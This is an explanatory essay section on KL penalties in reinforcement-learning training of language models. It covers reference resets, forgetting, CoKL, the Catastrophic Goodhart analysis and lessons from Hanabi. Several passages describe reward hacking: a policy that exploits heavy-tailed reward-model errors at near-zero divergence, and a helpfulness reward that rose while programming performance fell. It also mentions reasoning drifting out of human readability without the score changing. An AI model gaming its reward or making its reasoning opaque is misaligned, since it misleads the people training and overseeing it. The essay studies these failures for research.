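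A penalty can also make new methods hard to discover. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that putting the policy first in the penalty keeps a model within the range of answers its reference can already produce. The researchers put the reference first and adjust it to favour high-reward answers. Dropping the penalty wouldn't fully remove this limit, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the model tries.

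### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer. In *Scaling Up RL*, they argue that dropping the penalty suits models that have had no earlier tuning. They started from a distilled DeepSeek model that could already reason coherently, so drift could do more harm, and they kept the penalty with λ = 0.0001.

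Their main concern was entropy collapse, in which a model's answers to a question become almost identical. GRPO learns by comparing different answers, so it has little to learn from once they are alike. In the researchers' test, entropy dropped sharply early in training without a penalty. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 reduced the collapse, but so did two other methods, including DAPO's higher limit on increases in probability. The test measured variety and training stability, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the penalty added.

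Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty could come to dominate training as the model moved away from its reference. They replaced the reference with a recent version of the model when progress stalled or results got worse, rather than on a fixed schedule like DeepSeek's. In one case, the model's performance on programming problems fell suddenly and recovered after they reset the reference.

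The reset may not explain all of the improvement. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored information about recent updates, and that information could have caused the problem. The researchers also often changed the training data, the reward or the length limit between runs.

The report gives improvements over the whole process of 14.7 per cent in maths, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Part of the last gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. These results show that a model can learn a lot under a light penalty with a moving reference, but not whether it would have learned more or less without the penalty.

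### Does staying close preserve other abilities?

A model that learns one task may get worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning to find out what determines how much a model forgets. They trained a language model on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on skills that the training didn't cover.

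Reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better than supervised training did at the same level of performance on the new task, even though the researchers used no KL penalty. Supervised training often improved the new skill while weakening the old ones, especially in maths.

To see why, they built a small version of the problem. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then had to learn only whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the original network gives an image of a 4 these probabilities: 0.3 for "4", 0.1 for "2" and 0.6 for odd digits. Training can reach perfect accuracy in different ways:

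- Remove the odd answers and keep the ratio between the others, giving 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "2". The divergence from the original, with the new policy first, is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92.
- Always answer "2". The divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

Reinforcement learning tends toward the first solution because it samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. Supervised training copies the labels it is given, which may all be "2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges, under certain conditions, to the perfect policy closest to the starting point.

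The divergence on the new task predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. Calculated with the original policy first, it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Changes in the network's internal weights explained at most 58 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised training with labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, and the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that the divergence itself matters, rather than some other feature of the algorithm. They still don't know why a larger change on one task damages others, and they tested only models of moderate size.

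Their result seems to conflict with the Hanabi ablation, where an agent without a penalty moved far from its clone, but the two settings differ. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct answers earn the same reward, so training has no incentive towards unusual ones. In Hanabi, a private hint can earn slightly more than the human one, and the partner's behaviour changes as well. The Hanabi agent also trained for 20 billion steps. Entropy collapse in long reasoning runs is a further sign that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve the original mix of good answers.

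A penalty added to protect old abilities can also preserve mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the reference policy makes mistakes, the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty makes some too, whichever policy comes first in the divergence. In the Hanabi example, some of the clone's mistake likewise survived at every positive λ.

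The paper proposes a penalty called CoKL, which separates how often the model is right from how it divides its probability among the right answers. In theory, the model can then correct all its mistakes while keeping its usual preferences among correct answers. That would solve the problem in the earlier Hanabi example, where no single λ could keep a valuable convention and drop an equally common mistake. But CoKL requires knowing which answers are correct. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, whereas in Hanabi it's often unclear whether an unusual hint is a mistake or a convention.

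### A small divergence can still hide a large error

So far, the reward has been incomplete but mostly accurate. A reward model trained on human preferences can also be wrong about the answers it does score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They write the reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The penalty may fail when X is heavy-tailed, which means that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough.

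Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² under the reference. A policy could copy the reference almost all the time and produce one of these answers with a probability of 10/t. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10, because it gains more than t in a fraction 10/t of cases. The divergence from the reference is roughly

(10/t) · ln(10t)

With t = 1,000, that is about 0.09, and with t = 1,000,000 only about 0.00016. The measured reward stays high while the divergence approaches zero. The true value hardly changes, because the policy almost always acts like the reference.

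If the chance of a large error falls exponentially instead, as e⁻ᵗ, the same trick needs a divergence of about 10 however large t is, so the penalty does protect against it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed like this and unrelated to it, the true value can grow without limit as the penalty gets lighter. They expect the errors not to meet the second of these requirements in practice, since a reward model's errors are probably related to the quality of the answers.

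They also tested two reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that fooled one of them found only modest rewards. Using the best example 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. The proof therefore describes a possible failure, but these models show no sign of it. Even with heavy-tailed errors, reinforcement learning might not find the policies the proof describes.

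This failure requires rewards that can become extremely large, so it can't happen with a Hanabi score between 0 and 25, or with a program that marks a maths answer right or wrong. Rewards with an upper limit can still be misleading. When DeepSeek trained with a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

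### Which game results transfer?

The evidence about strong penalties transfers best, because it doesn't depend on having a partner. A reference that solves a problem badly can hold back a language model, as a weak clone holds back a Hanabi agent. But most of these tests used competition problems much like those in training, so they show that a penalty can limit improvement but provide less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problems. Lambert describes a comparison of training methods that provides some. After a change in how a task expressed directions, imitation training reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent. A model tuned only by imitation could therefore be a poor reference once the rules change.

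The results about private conventions apply mainly to language models that learn together, as in the negotiation and picture games. Developers who train several models as a team should expect the same problem, even if every message is in good English. Training a model with one fixed partner avoids some of this problem, but the model may learn to exploit that partner.

The Hanabi result that a light penalty kept an agent compatible with its clone is harder to apply to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't show that a light penalty toward a fixed reference would fail to keep reasoning readable, because DeepSeek kept replacing its reference, whereas the Hanabi clone stayed fixed. The comparisons of language mixing didn't vary λ, so they can't settle this either. Researchers can also see drift in a Hanabi score, because the team loses points when a partner misreads a hint, but a model's score on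 a maths test stays the same when a person can't follow its reasoning.
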